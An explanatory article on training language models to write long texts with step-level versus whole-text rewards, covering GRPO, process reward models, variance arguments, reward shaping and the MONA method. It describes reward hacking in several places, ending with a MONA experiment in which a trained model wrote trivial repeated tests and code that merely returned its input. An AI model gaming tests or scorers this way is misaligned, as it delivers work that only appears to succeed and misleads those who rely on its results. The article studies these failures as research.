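# Step-by-step rewards for training language models to write long texts: prospects and difficulties

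## Reinforcement learning from a reward model, and what changes when the text is long

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own writing. The model writes several texts, a scorer rates them, and training makes the model more likely to write texts like the ones that scored well. The scorer can give one score to a whole answer or a separate score to each part. Scores for parts are called step rewards, or process rewards, and they come from research on mathematics, where a part is one line of a solution. Researchers have since tried them on reports, explanations and stories. Such texts have no answer key, and whether step rewards can be used to train models to write them is still an open question.

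### The training loop

A prompt might ask for a 3,000-word report to a town council on whether to replace the town's street lights with LEDs. The language model being trained, called the policy, generates the report one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt yields a different report each time. A second model, the reward model, gives each finished report a numerical score. An update then adjusts the policy's weights to make the choices in high-scoring reports more probable and those in low-scoring reports less probable. This process repeats many thousands of times with other prompts.

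Most reward models are trained on comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the model is trained to score that answer higher than the other. A common substitute is a judge, a general language model prompted to rate or compare texts. Judges are cheaper, but Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that they tend to do worse than purpose-built reward models on tests of scoring accuracy.

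Either way the number is a stand-in for what readers want, and a policy that chases it too hard can wander off into odd text that happens to score well. The usual restraint is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. In the form Lambert gives, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for its next tokens have moved from the starting model's. Suppose the policy discovers that the reward model likes flattery and begins to praise the council in every paragraph. The starting model would hardly ever write that way, so the divergence grows and eats into the reward. A large β keeps the policy close to home, while a small one leaves it freer to pursue the score. The penalty is there to hold off over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher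 score still means a better text.

### GRPO with four reports

An update needs to know whether a score of 6 is good or bad. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answers by comparison. It samples several outputs for one prompt and measures each score against the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four reports on the street lights and the reward model gives them scores of 8, 6, 5 and 5. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.22.

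| Report | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +2 | +1.63 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | −1 | −0.82 |
| D | 5 | −1 | −0.82 |

Training makes the choices in report A more probable and those in C and D less probable. Report B contributes nothing because it is exactly average. A cap on each update stops the policy from changing too much in response to one batch.

Only score differences within the group affect the advantages. If the reward model had given every report two more points, the advantages would be the same, and if all four reports had tied, the policy would have learned nothing from them. Dividing by the standard deviation means that a narrow spread of scores moves the policy as strongly as a wide one. Scores of 5.2, 5.0, 4.9 and 4.9, for example, produce exactly the advantages in the table. Lambert discusses this bias towards prompts with little variation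 in score, and some researchers drop the division for that reason. When the reward model is noisy and the four reports are similar in quality, the policy can end up learning from the noise.

GRPO in this form also gives every token in a report the same advantage. If report A contains an excellent analysis of costs and a muddled recommendation, training reinforces both, because every token in the report has an advantage of +1.63.

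### Outcome rewards and step rewards

The score of 8 for report A is an outcome reward, which is a single score for the complete output. A step reward is a score for one part, or step, of the output. Depending on the design, a step may be a line of reasoning, a sentence, a paragraph or a section. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step given the steps before it. If a PRM gave the cost analysis in report A a high score and the recommendation a low one, training could treat the two differently. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an output caused its score, and step rewards are an attempt to solve it by scoring the parts directly.

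Step scores do not isolate the steps completely. In the version of GRPO for step scores, as Lambert describes it, a token's advantage is its return, the sum of the normalised step scores still to come. Training therefore credits the opening of the report for the sections after it as well as for its own quality. Lambert also points out that a PRM's labels record whether a step is correct, which does not necessarily show whether the solution is on the right path.

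Early work on step rewards for language models dealt with school arithmetic. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to mark the first major mistake in model-written solutions and trained a process reward model (PRM) on 1,560 marked solutions. They then used the PRM to train the policy. At each step, the policy proposed 96 candidates for the next line, the PRM picked one, and the policy continued from there. They trained the policy on the resulting solutions. It gave wrong final answers on 12.9 per cent of test problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for a policy that had the same starting point but was trained with a reward model that had learned only from whether final answers were right or wrong.

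So the step labels did not improve final answers and did little for the reasoning. Among problems with correct answers, the step-trained policy had a faulty line in 3.8 per cent and the outcome-trained one in 3.4 per cent, a gap well within the noise of the human ratings. Uesato and colleagues attributed the similar results to the outcome-trained reward model, which had more or less become a PRM. Its line-by-line predictions agreed 85 per cent of the time with the human labels for lines, but only 77 per cent of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. The researchers warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where a wrong line seldom leads to a right answer. A report on street lights can please its readers despite a bad paragraph, so there is less reason to expect a model that scores whole reports to learn to judge paragraphs without paragraph labels.

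OpenAI's better-known *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for the lines of 75,000 solutions to harder problems, and used them to train a PRM. A fixed model wrote many solutions to each test problem. The PRM estimated the probability that each line was correct and selected the solution with the highest product of these probabilities. The selected solution was right on 78.2 per cent of 500 problems. On a separate set of recent science and mathematics exam questions, the PRM's selections were right 72.9 per cent of the time, against 63.8 per cent for an outcome-trained reward model.

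Lightman and colleagues did not train the model that wrote the solutions on these scores, but left that as a natural next step. The difference matters for anyone who cites the paper in favour of training on step rewards. A PRM that selects among finished solutions is scoring text from a model that was not trained to raise those scores. Training on the scores changes the policy, and text that the PRM wrongly scores highly becomes more common. The experiment is good evidence that a PRM can recognise a sound solution in mathematics, but it leaves open what happens when a policy is trained on the PRM's scores.

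### Ordinary practice for long texts

Training for long-form writing has mostly relied on scores for the whole text. For example, *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model on outputs of up to 14,000 tokens, combining three scores.

The length score compares the text with a target range that another language model predicts from the prompt. For a 3,000-word piece, the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words. A text within the range scores 1, and a shorter one scores its length divided by the lower limit, so a text of 1,350 words scores 0.5. The writing score comes from a reward model trained on human preferences for fluency, coherence and helpfulness. The format score checks that a planning segment precedes the text and deducts for repetition. Without that deduction, the policy could reach the target length by writing nearly the same paragraph over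 and over. This would be reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that do not serve the task. Wu and colleagues turn each score into its own advantage and average the three, so that no score dominates just because its values are larger. They also remove the KL penalty by setting β to zero.

Wu and colleagues tracked progress on 100 writing prompts by having a judge compare the model's texts with those of six other models, then computing Elo ratings from the results. The rating rose from 200 to over 600 when the model wrote directly, and to about 1,200 when it planned first. With extra pretraining on books, reports and papers as well, it reached about 1,400. These gains are large, but some of the rise may reflect preferences shared by the judge and the writing reward model, since the judge was Qwen2.5-72B and the reward model was built on it. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge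 that the writing score does not capture factual accuracy in detail, which is a serious gap for a report to a council.

A successor, *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), refines the scoring but still applies it to the whole text. A language model writes a rubric for each prompt, with five to eight criteria and descriptions of what earns each score. A judge scores the complete response on every criterion, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points available. Its 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.863 on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests, while the much larger LongWriter-Zero scored 0.802. The reward is only part of the explanation, since the model also receives the rubric before it writes and first trains on selected examples.

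Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose to score the whole response. They argue that judgements about organisation, support and consistency depend on relations across the text, and that a score for one of these need not belong to any particular token. The more detailed rubric gives the policy more information about which qualities matter, but not about where they occur in the text.

### Why mathematics is a poor guide

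*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of training on video scripts, lists three ways open-ended tasks differ from mathematics and code: no automatic check of overall quality exists, the output must meet several requirements at once, and each request has many valid responses.

When the text is long, the most obvious loss is a known answer to check against. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known one to set the reward, which is then called a verifiable reward. DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, with simple rules for correctness and format, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's score on a well-known competition exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during that training. No such rule can determine whether a council's report is good. According to the DeepSeek team, using a language model to compare an answer with a reference works for answers of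 a phrase or a sentence but carries over poorly to long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective.

Step scores are especially hard to assign when a text can be written well in many ways. A line of algebra either follows from the lines above it or does not, but the street-light report could open with the electricity bill, residents' complaints about dark corners, or the recommendation itself. A paragraph on maintenance contracts might be essential in one of these reports and a digression in another, so its score has to depend on the report's plan, which the scorer may have to infer.

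Some qualities also depend on how the parts of a text fit together. Suppose the costs section of a report gives the new lights a payback period of six years, and the recommendation assumes ten. Each passage may read well, but a scorer that evaluates one section at a time will miss the contradiction. A PRM's input includes the earlier steps, so it could catch the contradiction when it scores the recommendation, but it cannot go back and lower the introduction's score for a promise that the report never keeps. Tian and colleagues similarly observe that two scripts may include everything requested and still differ in how well events follow from one another across scenes.

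### DeepSeek's verdict on process reward models

By the time researchers turned to long texts, step rewards had already lost favour in reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025 and one of the most influential accounts of how to train a reasoning model, lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because labels from models may be unsatisfactory and labels from people do not scale. Third, a PRM that is itself a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the whole process. The team did find PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which fits the results of Lightman and colleagues, but concluded that the benefit in large-scale training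 was small compared with the added computation.

The verdict deserves some weight because the team had the means to try the method at scale, but the team gives no numbers and does not describe the experiments. It also says that its failures do not show that the approach cannot produce good reasoning models.

The DeepSeek team's objections to step-by-step rewards do not all apply equally to long texts. Defining a step, and telling whether it is right, looks harder for a report than for a proof. Reward hacking, however, was the team's objection to learned reward models in general. For reasoning tasks, the team avoided both outcome and process reward models and used rules instead. Trainers of long-form writing can't do that, because whole-text scores also come from a learned model or a judge. The relevant comparison is therefore between two imperfect scorers, and DeepSeek did not make it. When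 the team had to train on general requests, it used reward models that scored the whole response, and only in the last 400 of 1,700 training updates, because it had found that longer exposure to the preference scores could lead to reward hacking. The team describes dependable reward models for writing as difficult to construct.

### The case for step rewards in four premises

The argument for training on step rewards in long-form generation rests on four premises, and it needs all of them.

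1. **One score is a weak signal for a long text.** LongWriter-Zero assigns a single advantage to as many as 14,000 token choices, good and bad together. If the policy can sort these out well enough by comparing many samples, step rewards solve a problem that it does not have.

2. **Raising the scores of the parts improves the whole.** In arithmetic this is nearly automatic, since a solution with no wrong lines is a right solution. A report made of strong sections can still contradict itself.

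3. **It is possible to mark off the parts and score them reliably.** Lightman and colleagues could put a line break between steps and ask people whether each line was correct. For prose, someone has to decide where a step ends and what would make it a good one when there is no right answer to work towards.

4. **The scores stay accurate when a model trains against them.** A scorer can do well on texts that the policy wrote before training and fail on the texts it learns to write afterwards. Selecting among finished solutions, as in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, hardly tests this premise.

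## Why one score for a whole document is a weak signal

When GRPO gave report A an advantage of +1.63, training reinforced the muddled recommendation as strongly as the excellent cost analysis. Over many samples such mistakes tend to cancel out, because muddled recommendations also turn up in reports that score badly. The first premise therefore holds if a long text needs so many samples for this to happen that it is worth scoring each part separately.

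### The update for a document of T paragraphs

Training tries to raise the policy's expected score. This is the score of each possible document times the probability that the policy writes it, added up over all documents. The scorer stays fixed, so an update can raise the expected score only by changing the probabilities. The direction of steepest improvement is the policy gradient, which OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its Spinning Up tutorial on reinforcement learning, derives as

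policy gradient = average of [ R × ∇ log P(document) ]

Here R is the document's score, and ∇ log P(document) is the direction to move the policy's weights to make that document more probable. The average is over documents that the policy writes.

The policy writes each paragraph given the prompt and the paragraphs before it. The probability of the document is therefore the product of T paragraph probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

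policy gradient = average of [ R × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T) ]

where g_t is the direction that makes paragraph t more probable, given everything before it. All T directions have the same multiplier, R.

Now suppose that R is the sum of a score for each paragraph, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, use this assumption to show what a single score does to one paragraph:

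update for paragraph t = g_t × (r_t + the scores of all the other paragraphs)

Their own method, SH-PRM, keeps only r_t. The sum makes the calculation easy, but it is a simplification, since a judge reading a whole report does not usually add up marks for paragraphs.

### One bad paragraph among six

Take four new reports on the street lights, each with six paragraphs marked out of 10.

| Report | Paragraphs 1–5 (each) | Paragraph 6 | Total | Advantage |
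|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 8 | 1 | 41 | −1.41 |
| F | 7 | 7 | 42 | 0 |
| G | 7 | 7 | 42 | 0 |
| H | 7 | 8 | 43 | +1.41 |

The first five paragraphs of report E are the best in the group, but training makes all five less probable because the sixth is very bad. The first five paragraphs of report H are no better than those of F and G, yet training reinforces them because H has a slightly better ending.

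If the reports follow a common outline, GRPO could instead compare them paragraph by paragraph. It would then give each of the first five paragraphs of report E an advantage of +1.73 and the sixth an advantage of −1.71. With whole-report scores, GRPO reinforces strong openings only in batches where they come with a decent ending.

### How the noise grows with length

How long they wait depends on how much the total varies for reasons unrelated to them. Xu and colleagues analyse this through the variance of the total score, which they treat as the main source of variance in the update:

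variance of R = sum of the paragraph variances + 2 × sum of the covariances between pairs

If T paragraph scores are independent and each has variance σ², their covariances are zero and their sum has variance Tσ². If the scores are perfectly correlated, every covariance is σ² and the sum has variance T²σ². For six paragraphs with variance 1, the sum has variance 6 if the scores are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, each of the fifteen pairs adds 2, so the variance is 6 + 30 = 36.

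If the scores of a report's six paragraphs are independent, each accounts for one sixth of the variation in the total, and the rest is noise when judging that paragraph. Xu and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio at roughly 1/T for a report of T paragraphs. Averaging over T times as many reports offsets the noise, so a six-paragraph report needs about six times as many samples as it would with paragraph scores, and a thirty-paragraph report about thirty times as many. That is a large increase but hardly prohibitive. The model has to write more text, but the number of scores stays about the same, since six reports with one score each use as many as one report with six.

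The case that gives 36 is harmless for credit assignment, although Xu and colleagues present it as more severe than the case that gives 6. When all six paragraphs are good or bad together, the total ranks the reports exactly as any one paragraph's score would. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale, so every paragraph gets the advantage that its own score would have given it. The calculation below adds a case between these two.

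| Correlation between paragraph scores | Variance of the total | Share of that variation that one paragraph's score accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 15 | 42% |
| 1 | 36 | 100% |

Xu and colleagues expect paragraph scores in real documents to be somewhat correlated, because a quality such as readability tends to affect the whole text. A single score should therefore work tolerably well for style, which fits LongWriter-Zero's large gains on whole-text scores for fluency, coherence and helpfulness. It should work less well for qualities that vary between paragraphs, probably including factual accuracy.

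### Removing the rewards that came before

Training can remove some of the noise. The scores of paragraphs 1 to 3 are already fixed when the policy writes paragraph 4, and OpenAI's tutorial shows that leaving them out of paragraph 4's update does not bias it.

The proof uses the fact that probabilities add up to one. An update that makes one version of a paragraph more probable must make others less probable, and the average of g_t over everything the policy might write at that point is exactly zero. Suppose the policy writes version *a* of paragraph 4 with probability 0.75 and version *b* with probability 0.25, and a single weight controls the choice. Then g₄ is +0.25 for *a* and −0.75 for *b*, and its average is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. If the first three paragraphs earned 20 points, they contribute +5 to the update when the policy writes *a* and −15 when it writes *b*. The average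 is still zero, but any single sample changes the weight by a large amount that has nothing to do with the quality of paragraph 4.

This leaves the reward-to-go, the sum of the scores from paragraph t onwards. Suppose six paragraphs have independent scores, each with variance 1. The variance of the multiplier was 6 for every paragraph, and is now 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 from the first paragraph to the last. It stays at 6 for the first paragraph because all the others come after it, and drops to 1 for the last because only that paragraph's own score is left.

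Later scores must be kept because a paragraph can affect what follows. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, which sets out the full proof, illustrates how earlier and later events differ with the example of someone who chooses each morning between jogging and going to work early. If we know they went to work early, we can infer that they did not jog, but we cannot infer their choice from anything that happened before it. Similarly, a poor score for the recommendation is evidence about which cost analysis the policy wrote earlier. Dropping later scores therefore changes what the training rewards.

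Xu and colleagues describe the interference from other paragraphs as a structural flaw that no amount of sampling removes, and in their experiments a larger group still did worse than paragraph-level training. Their proof supports only the narrower claim that a single score is noisy, but not biased, if the total is the right thing to maximise. Scores that a paragraph cannot influence average out with enough samples, and scores that it can influence are part of its proper credit.

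An outcome reward gives only one score for the whole document, so the earlier paragraphs' scores cannot be subtracted directly. The usual substitute is to subtract a baseline, which is a prediction of the final score from the text so far. This does not bias the update either, and it removes the part of the final score that was predictable from the earlier paragraphs. GRPO cannot do this because its baseline, the group mean, is the same for every paragraph.

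A predictor could be trained to forecast the final score after each step, but Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, cites experiments on reasoning in which predictors trained on outcomes gave nearly the same forecast for every early step. Emadi's explanation is that each later step makes a good start harder to distinguish from a bad one, so evidence about an early step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps after it. In one worked example with 10,000 samples, final scores are informative only about roughly the last 47 steps. Sampling more attempts from the same starting point helps little because their outcomes are correlated.

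This fading carries over only partly to long texts. In Emadi's model, an early step affects the outcome through the steps that follow. But a judge of a report reads the opening directly, and a bad opening remains on the page however good the rest is. The fading should matter mainly for indirect effects, such as when an outline in the first paragraph leads to a weak argument in the twentieth.

### The argument that step scores are unnecessary

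Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) challenge this premise in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They prove that learning from total scores is statistically no harder than learning from step scores, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps, provided that the data cover a wide enough range of cases.

They start with a fixed collection of outputs from an existing policy, each with a total score, and assume that each total is the sum of unrecorded step rewards. They then search for a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, and train on those rewards. This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only totals, which is possible with enough receipts for different baskets.

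For any policy π, the error in its estimated expected score is at most about

H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|𝓡|/δ) / n )

where H is the number of steps, n the number of scored outputs, |𝓡| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the accepted chance of failure. To keep the error fixed, n has to grow in proportion to C and to the cube of H. Under this bound, doubling the length can require eight times as many outputs, so "no harder" leaves room for a considerable extra cost.

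The crucial quantity is C, the state-action concentrability coefficient:

C = the largest value, over all steps h, states s and actions a, of d^π(s, a) / d^old(s, a)

Here d^π(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in state s at step h and takes action a there, and d^old(s, a) is the same probability for the policy that generated the data. The theorem assumes that C is bounded for every policy that training might produce. If C is 10 and the new policy has a 1 per cent chance of reaching a given state and taking a given action there, the old policy must have had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of doing the same. A more cautious version of the algorithm needs C to be bounded only for the best policy. The theorem also requires that the true reward function is among the candidates.

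### Whether long texts meet the assumption

The assumption is reasonable for a game like chess, where many sequences of moves lead to the same position and all contribute data about it. In text generation, the state is normally everything written so far, so only one sequence of paragraphs leads to a given state. By the last paragraph, the state and action together are the whole document, so C is at least as large as the biggest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a complete text.

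Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their result to Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. They write that when each token is an action, their coefficient essentially reduces to the one for whole outputs.

That coefficient grows very quickly with length. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of six paragraphs, the ratio for the document is 2⁶ = 64. If it gives each of 14,000 tokens a probability 1 per cent higher, the ratio is about 10⁶⁰. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) makes the same point in general form, showing that a coverage coefficient can be at most 2 for each action but at least 2^H for a sequence of H actions.

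Long texts therefore do not meet the assumption if it is taken literally. They might meet it if texts that make the same points counted as the same state. For example, thousands of reports give a payback period for new lights, and a reward function that depended on the content of such a passage could be learned from all of them. But the state would then be a summary of the text so far, which would have to keep everything that affects later scores, and Jia and colleagues do not show how to build such a summary for prose.

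Their theorem also concerns a fixed set of data, whereas GRPO collects new samples from the current policy as it trains. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to that case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They find that learning from outcomes is again almost as efficient as learning from step rewards, but only under a similar condition on coverage. They also construct a family of problems where the number of attempts needed grows with the square of the number of features in the reward function when learning from step rewards, but exponentially when learning from outcomes alone. These problems have only two steps, so the difficulty comes from the form of the reward and not from length.

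*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes a setting where each prompt has exactly one correct response and the reward is 1 or 0. It shows that outcome rewards work efficiently if the starting model has a reasonable chance of producing that response. If the model does little better than guessing, the number of scores needed can grow exponentially with the length of the response, while rewards for each token avoid this. A combination lock with six dials of ten digits each behaves similarly. There are a million combinations to try if the lock only opens or stays shut, but at most 60 settings if each dial clicks when it is right.

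Writing a report differs from opening a lock because many versions are acceptable, the scores are graded, and a capable model will produce something passable on most attempts. The exponential barrier would matter only for writing that the starting model almost never produces. For ordinary improvement, the linear scaling from the variance calculation is the better guide.

### Step-level credit that GRPO already contains

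Sullivan and Koller (2026) give a different reason to doubt that step scores are needed. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, they prove that when several samples in a group begin with the same words, GRPO already treats the shared beginning as a step. The implied reward for that step is the average score of the samples that share it.

The earlier GRPO example, in which four reports scored 8, 6, 5 and 5, shows why. Suppose reports A and D, which scored 8 and 5, open with the same sentence. A's advantage of +1.63 raises the probability of that sentence and D's advantage of −0.82 lowers it, for an average of +0.41. A step reward of 6.5, the mean of the two scores, would give the same result, since (6.5 − 6) / 1.22 = 0.41. Once the two reports diverge, each continuation gets its own report's advantage. The proof assumes one update per batch and a version of GRPO that weights all tokens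 equally.

Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and checked how often samples in a group shared a beginning. With six samples per group, all but 12 of 6,700 groups contained samples that did, and with 36 per group, every group did. The shared beginnings became longer as training went on and the model's answers grew more alike.

These figures are weak evidence about long free texts. A group counts as overlapping if only two samples start with the same token, and outputs were limited to 4,096 tokens. The shared beginning of two samples ends at the first token where they differ, even if they later make identical points. Suppose two reports had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing on each next token, which is a high estimate for prose. More than half of such pairs would differ within 14 tokens, and fewer than 1 per cent would still match after 90. The built-in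 credit would cover a title and perhaps an opening sentence, but not the cost analysis on the third page.

The result is also an equivalence, so it describes the update GRPO already makes and adds no information. Sullivan and Koller found that the hidden step rewards can do harm. If the best sample in a group shares its beginning with two poor ones, the average reward for that beginning can fall below the group mean, and training then makes the start of the best sample less probable. Their correction, which divides each token's contribution by the number of samples that share it, improved results in 15 of 20 mathematics comparisons.

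Trainers can also create shared beginnings by stopping a report partway, having the policy finish it several times and scoring the finished versions. The average score estimates the unfinished report's expected final score, and the change in that average when a paragraph is added is that paragraph's advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that training on exact advantages of this kind leads to the same best policy as training on the original reward. Rewarding each step with the expected final score, instead of the change in it, can lead to a worse policy.

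This method gives each paragraph its own credit without anyone having to define what makes a paragraph good, because the judge still scores only complete reports. However, it takes a lot of computation. For a single six-paragraph report, generating eight continuations from the end of each of the first five paragraphs requires 120 extra paragraphs, equivalent to 20 full reports, and 40 more scores from the judge.

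## What is lost when each passage is trained only on its own score

Changing a paragraph can affect the scores of later paragraphs but not earlier ones, so training can safely leave only the earlier scores out of that paragraph's update. SH-PRM leaves out both, which is safe only if the second premise holds and raising the scores of the parts improves the whole.

### An opening that pays off later

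Suppose the policy can open the street-light report in two ways. Opening A is a lively anecdote about a dark alley, but it gives the second paragraph nothing to build on. Opening B sets out the decision the council has to make. It is duller, but the second paragraph can go straight to the options.

| Opening | Its own score | Score of the second paragraph | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 6 |
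| B | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Suppose GRPO samples two reports with opening A and two with opening B. If it computes advantages from the openings' own scores (4, 4, 3 and 3), A gets +1 and B gets −1. If it uses the reports' total scores (6, 6, 8 and 8), A gets −1 and B gets +1. Training on the openings' own scores therefore pushes the policy towards the opening that leads to the worse report.

Unlike the noise in a whole-document score, this error is a bias, so more samples do not reduce it. A larger group only confirms that A's own score is higher than B's.

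The size of the loss depends on how much the passages affect one another. Opening B gives up 1 point at first and gains 3 later. If it gained only half a point later, A would be the right choice, and training on the opening's own score would have led the model to it. In a set of separate answers to residents' questions, passages hardly affect each other, so training each on its own score should work well. An argument or a mystery story is much harder because its passages depend on each other.

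### A clue, a definition and a repeated point

In a detective story, the first chapter mentions that the gardener winds his watch with his left hand, and the solution in the last chapter depends on this detail. A scorer reading only the first chapter sees the detail as irrelevant and may lower the score slightly. If each chapter is trained only on its own score, the policy learns to drop the clue. The last chapter then scores badly because nothing earlier supports its solution, and the policy can respond only by changing the last chapter, perhaps by having the gardener confess. The likely result is a story made of sound chapters that no plot connects.

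A lost definition is easier to restore than a lost clue. Suppose a report explains colour temperature on page 2 because page 12 relies on it. The explanation slows page 2 down, so the policy may learn to cut it. A scorer will then mark page 12 down for using an unexplained term, and the policy can fix this by explaining the term there. Page 12 becomes clumsier, but the reader still gets the definition. The policy cannot move the clue in this way, because a clue that first appears alongside the solution is useless.

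Whether training removes repetition depends mostly on what text the scorer is given. Two sections might both explain, and explain well, that LEDs halve the electricity bill. A scorer given one section at a time rates both highly, and adding later scores to the first section's credit changes nothing, since those scores are high too. A scorer that is also given the earlier text can lower the second section's score, and training each section on its own score is then enough to remove the repetition. Later scores matter only if the point belongs in the second section. In that case the first section should have left it out, and only a penalty passed back from the second would discourage the first from including it.

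### Step rewards that leave the best document unchanged

Crediting each paragraph with later scores as well as its own removes this bias. But if the trainer's goal is a high score for the finished document, and the step rewards are added to that score, the total can be highest for a document that doesn't have the highest final score. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which extra rewards are harmless.

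Klassen's (2016) lecture on their paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the danger with a bicycle. Every move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. Moving forward now earns 2 points and moving back loses 1, so repeating the two moves forever earns more than reaching the goal. The same problem occurred in a 1998 experiment, where a simulated cyclist learned to circle its starting point.

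The remedy is to charge for moving back what the designer pays for moving forward. Ng and colleagues give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and set the extra reward for moving from s to s′ at

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For a document, s is the text before a paragraph and s′ is the text after it. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and it equals 1 if they count in full. The extra reward is then the change in potential. Over a document of T paragraphs, the extra rewards add up to

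(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Φ₀ is the potential of the prompt alone, so it is the same for every document. With no discount, the potential of a finished document must be zero. Every document's extra rewards then sum to −Φ₀, and adding the same number to every document's score doesn't change their ranking.

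The best policy therefore stays the best. Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the task, any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive constant can make a worse policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to all reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

For text, the only condition that constrains the extra rewards is that their total must be the same for every finished document. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain potential-based rewards through loops, around which the extra rewards must sum to zero. A growing text never returns to an earlier state, so it has no loops, and any set of paragraph scores can be written as changes in a potential by using the running total as the potential. But ordinary paragraph scores do not add up to the same number for every document, so they change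 which report is best unless their sum is itself what the trainer wants to maximise.

Suppose a judge gives the finished report 6 points if it starts with opening A and 8 if it starts with opening B. The trainer adds shaping rewards, using a PRM's rating of the unfinished text as the potential. That rating is 0 for the prompt, 4 after opening A and 3 after opening B.

| | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
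| Shaping reward for the opening | +4 | +3 |
| Shaping reward for the second paragraph | −4 | −3 |
| Judge's score for the finished report | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 6 | 8 |

The PRM gives the wrong opening a higher score, but B still has the higher total. The guarantee holds only if training credits the opening with the rewards for everything that follows. A policy trained on immediate rewards still chooses A, because A's opening scores +4 and B's scores +3.

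Immediate rewards are enough with only one potential, the best final score that the policy can expect from each unfinished text. This score is 6 after A and 8 after B, so B immediately earns 2 points more than A. Klassen points out that with this potential the optimal value of every state becomes zero, which makes learning easy. But computing this potential requires already knowing how to write the report.

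With any other potential, shaping only subtracts a baseline from the final score. The shaping rewards from paragraph t onwards sum to minus the potential of the text before t, so the paragraph's return is the final score minus a number fixed before the policy wrote the paragraph. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for several learning algorithms: a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential added to its value estimates. A good potential can speed up training, but it cannot make a policy plant clues if they don't affect the final score.

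### The case for ignoring later scores

Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that leaving out later rewards can be an advantage. When training passes rewards back to earlier steps, it reinforces an early passage that sets up a cheat as much as one that sets up a good ending. For example, if a judge scores each section of a report on whether it delivers what the introduction promised, the policy could learn to write introductions that promise almost nothing.

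*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, meaning an undesired strategy that earns a high return and needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. The paper's remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The three rules below differ in the quantity that a step *a*, taken after text *s*, is chosen to maximise.

| Training | Quantity that each step maximises |
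|---|---|
| Ordinary | r(s, a) + expected later rewards |
| Myopic | r(s, a) |
| MONA | rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a) |

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, which is an estimate by an overseer (a person or a model) of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. Because foresight comes only from the overseer, the policy learns to prepare for later steps in ways that the overseer understands and likes.

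If an overseer expects a second paragraph worth 2 after opening A and 5 after opening B, MONA gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 8. The overseer's estimate can be fairly rough. The true gap between the second paragraphs is 3 points, and B scores higher as long as the overseer estimates it at more than 1 point. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the value of continuing optimally. If the approval equals the value of letting an expert continue, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert.

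### What the MONA experiments found

The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings. Both methods received the same step scores and differed only in whether later scores counted towards earlier steps.

In a programming task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a problem and then code to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not coverage, and the code's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with the ordinary method repeated one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA-trained model earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

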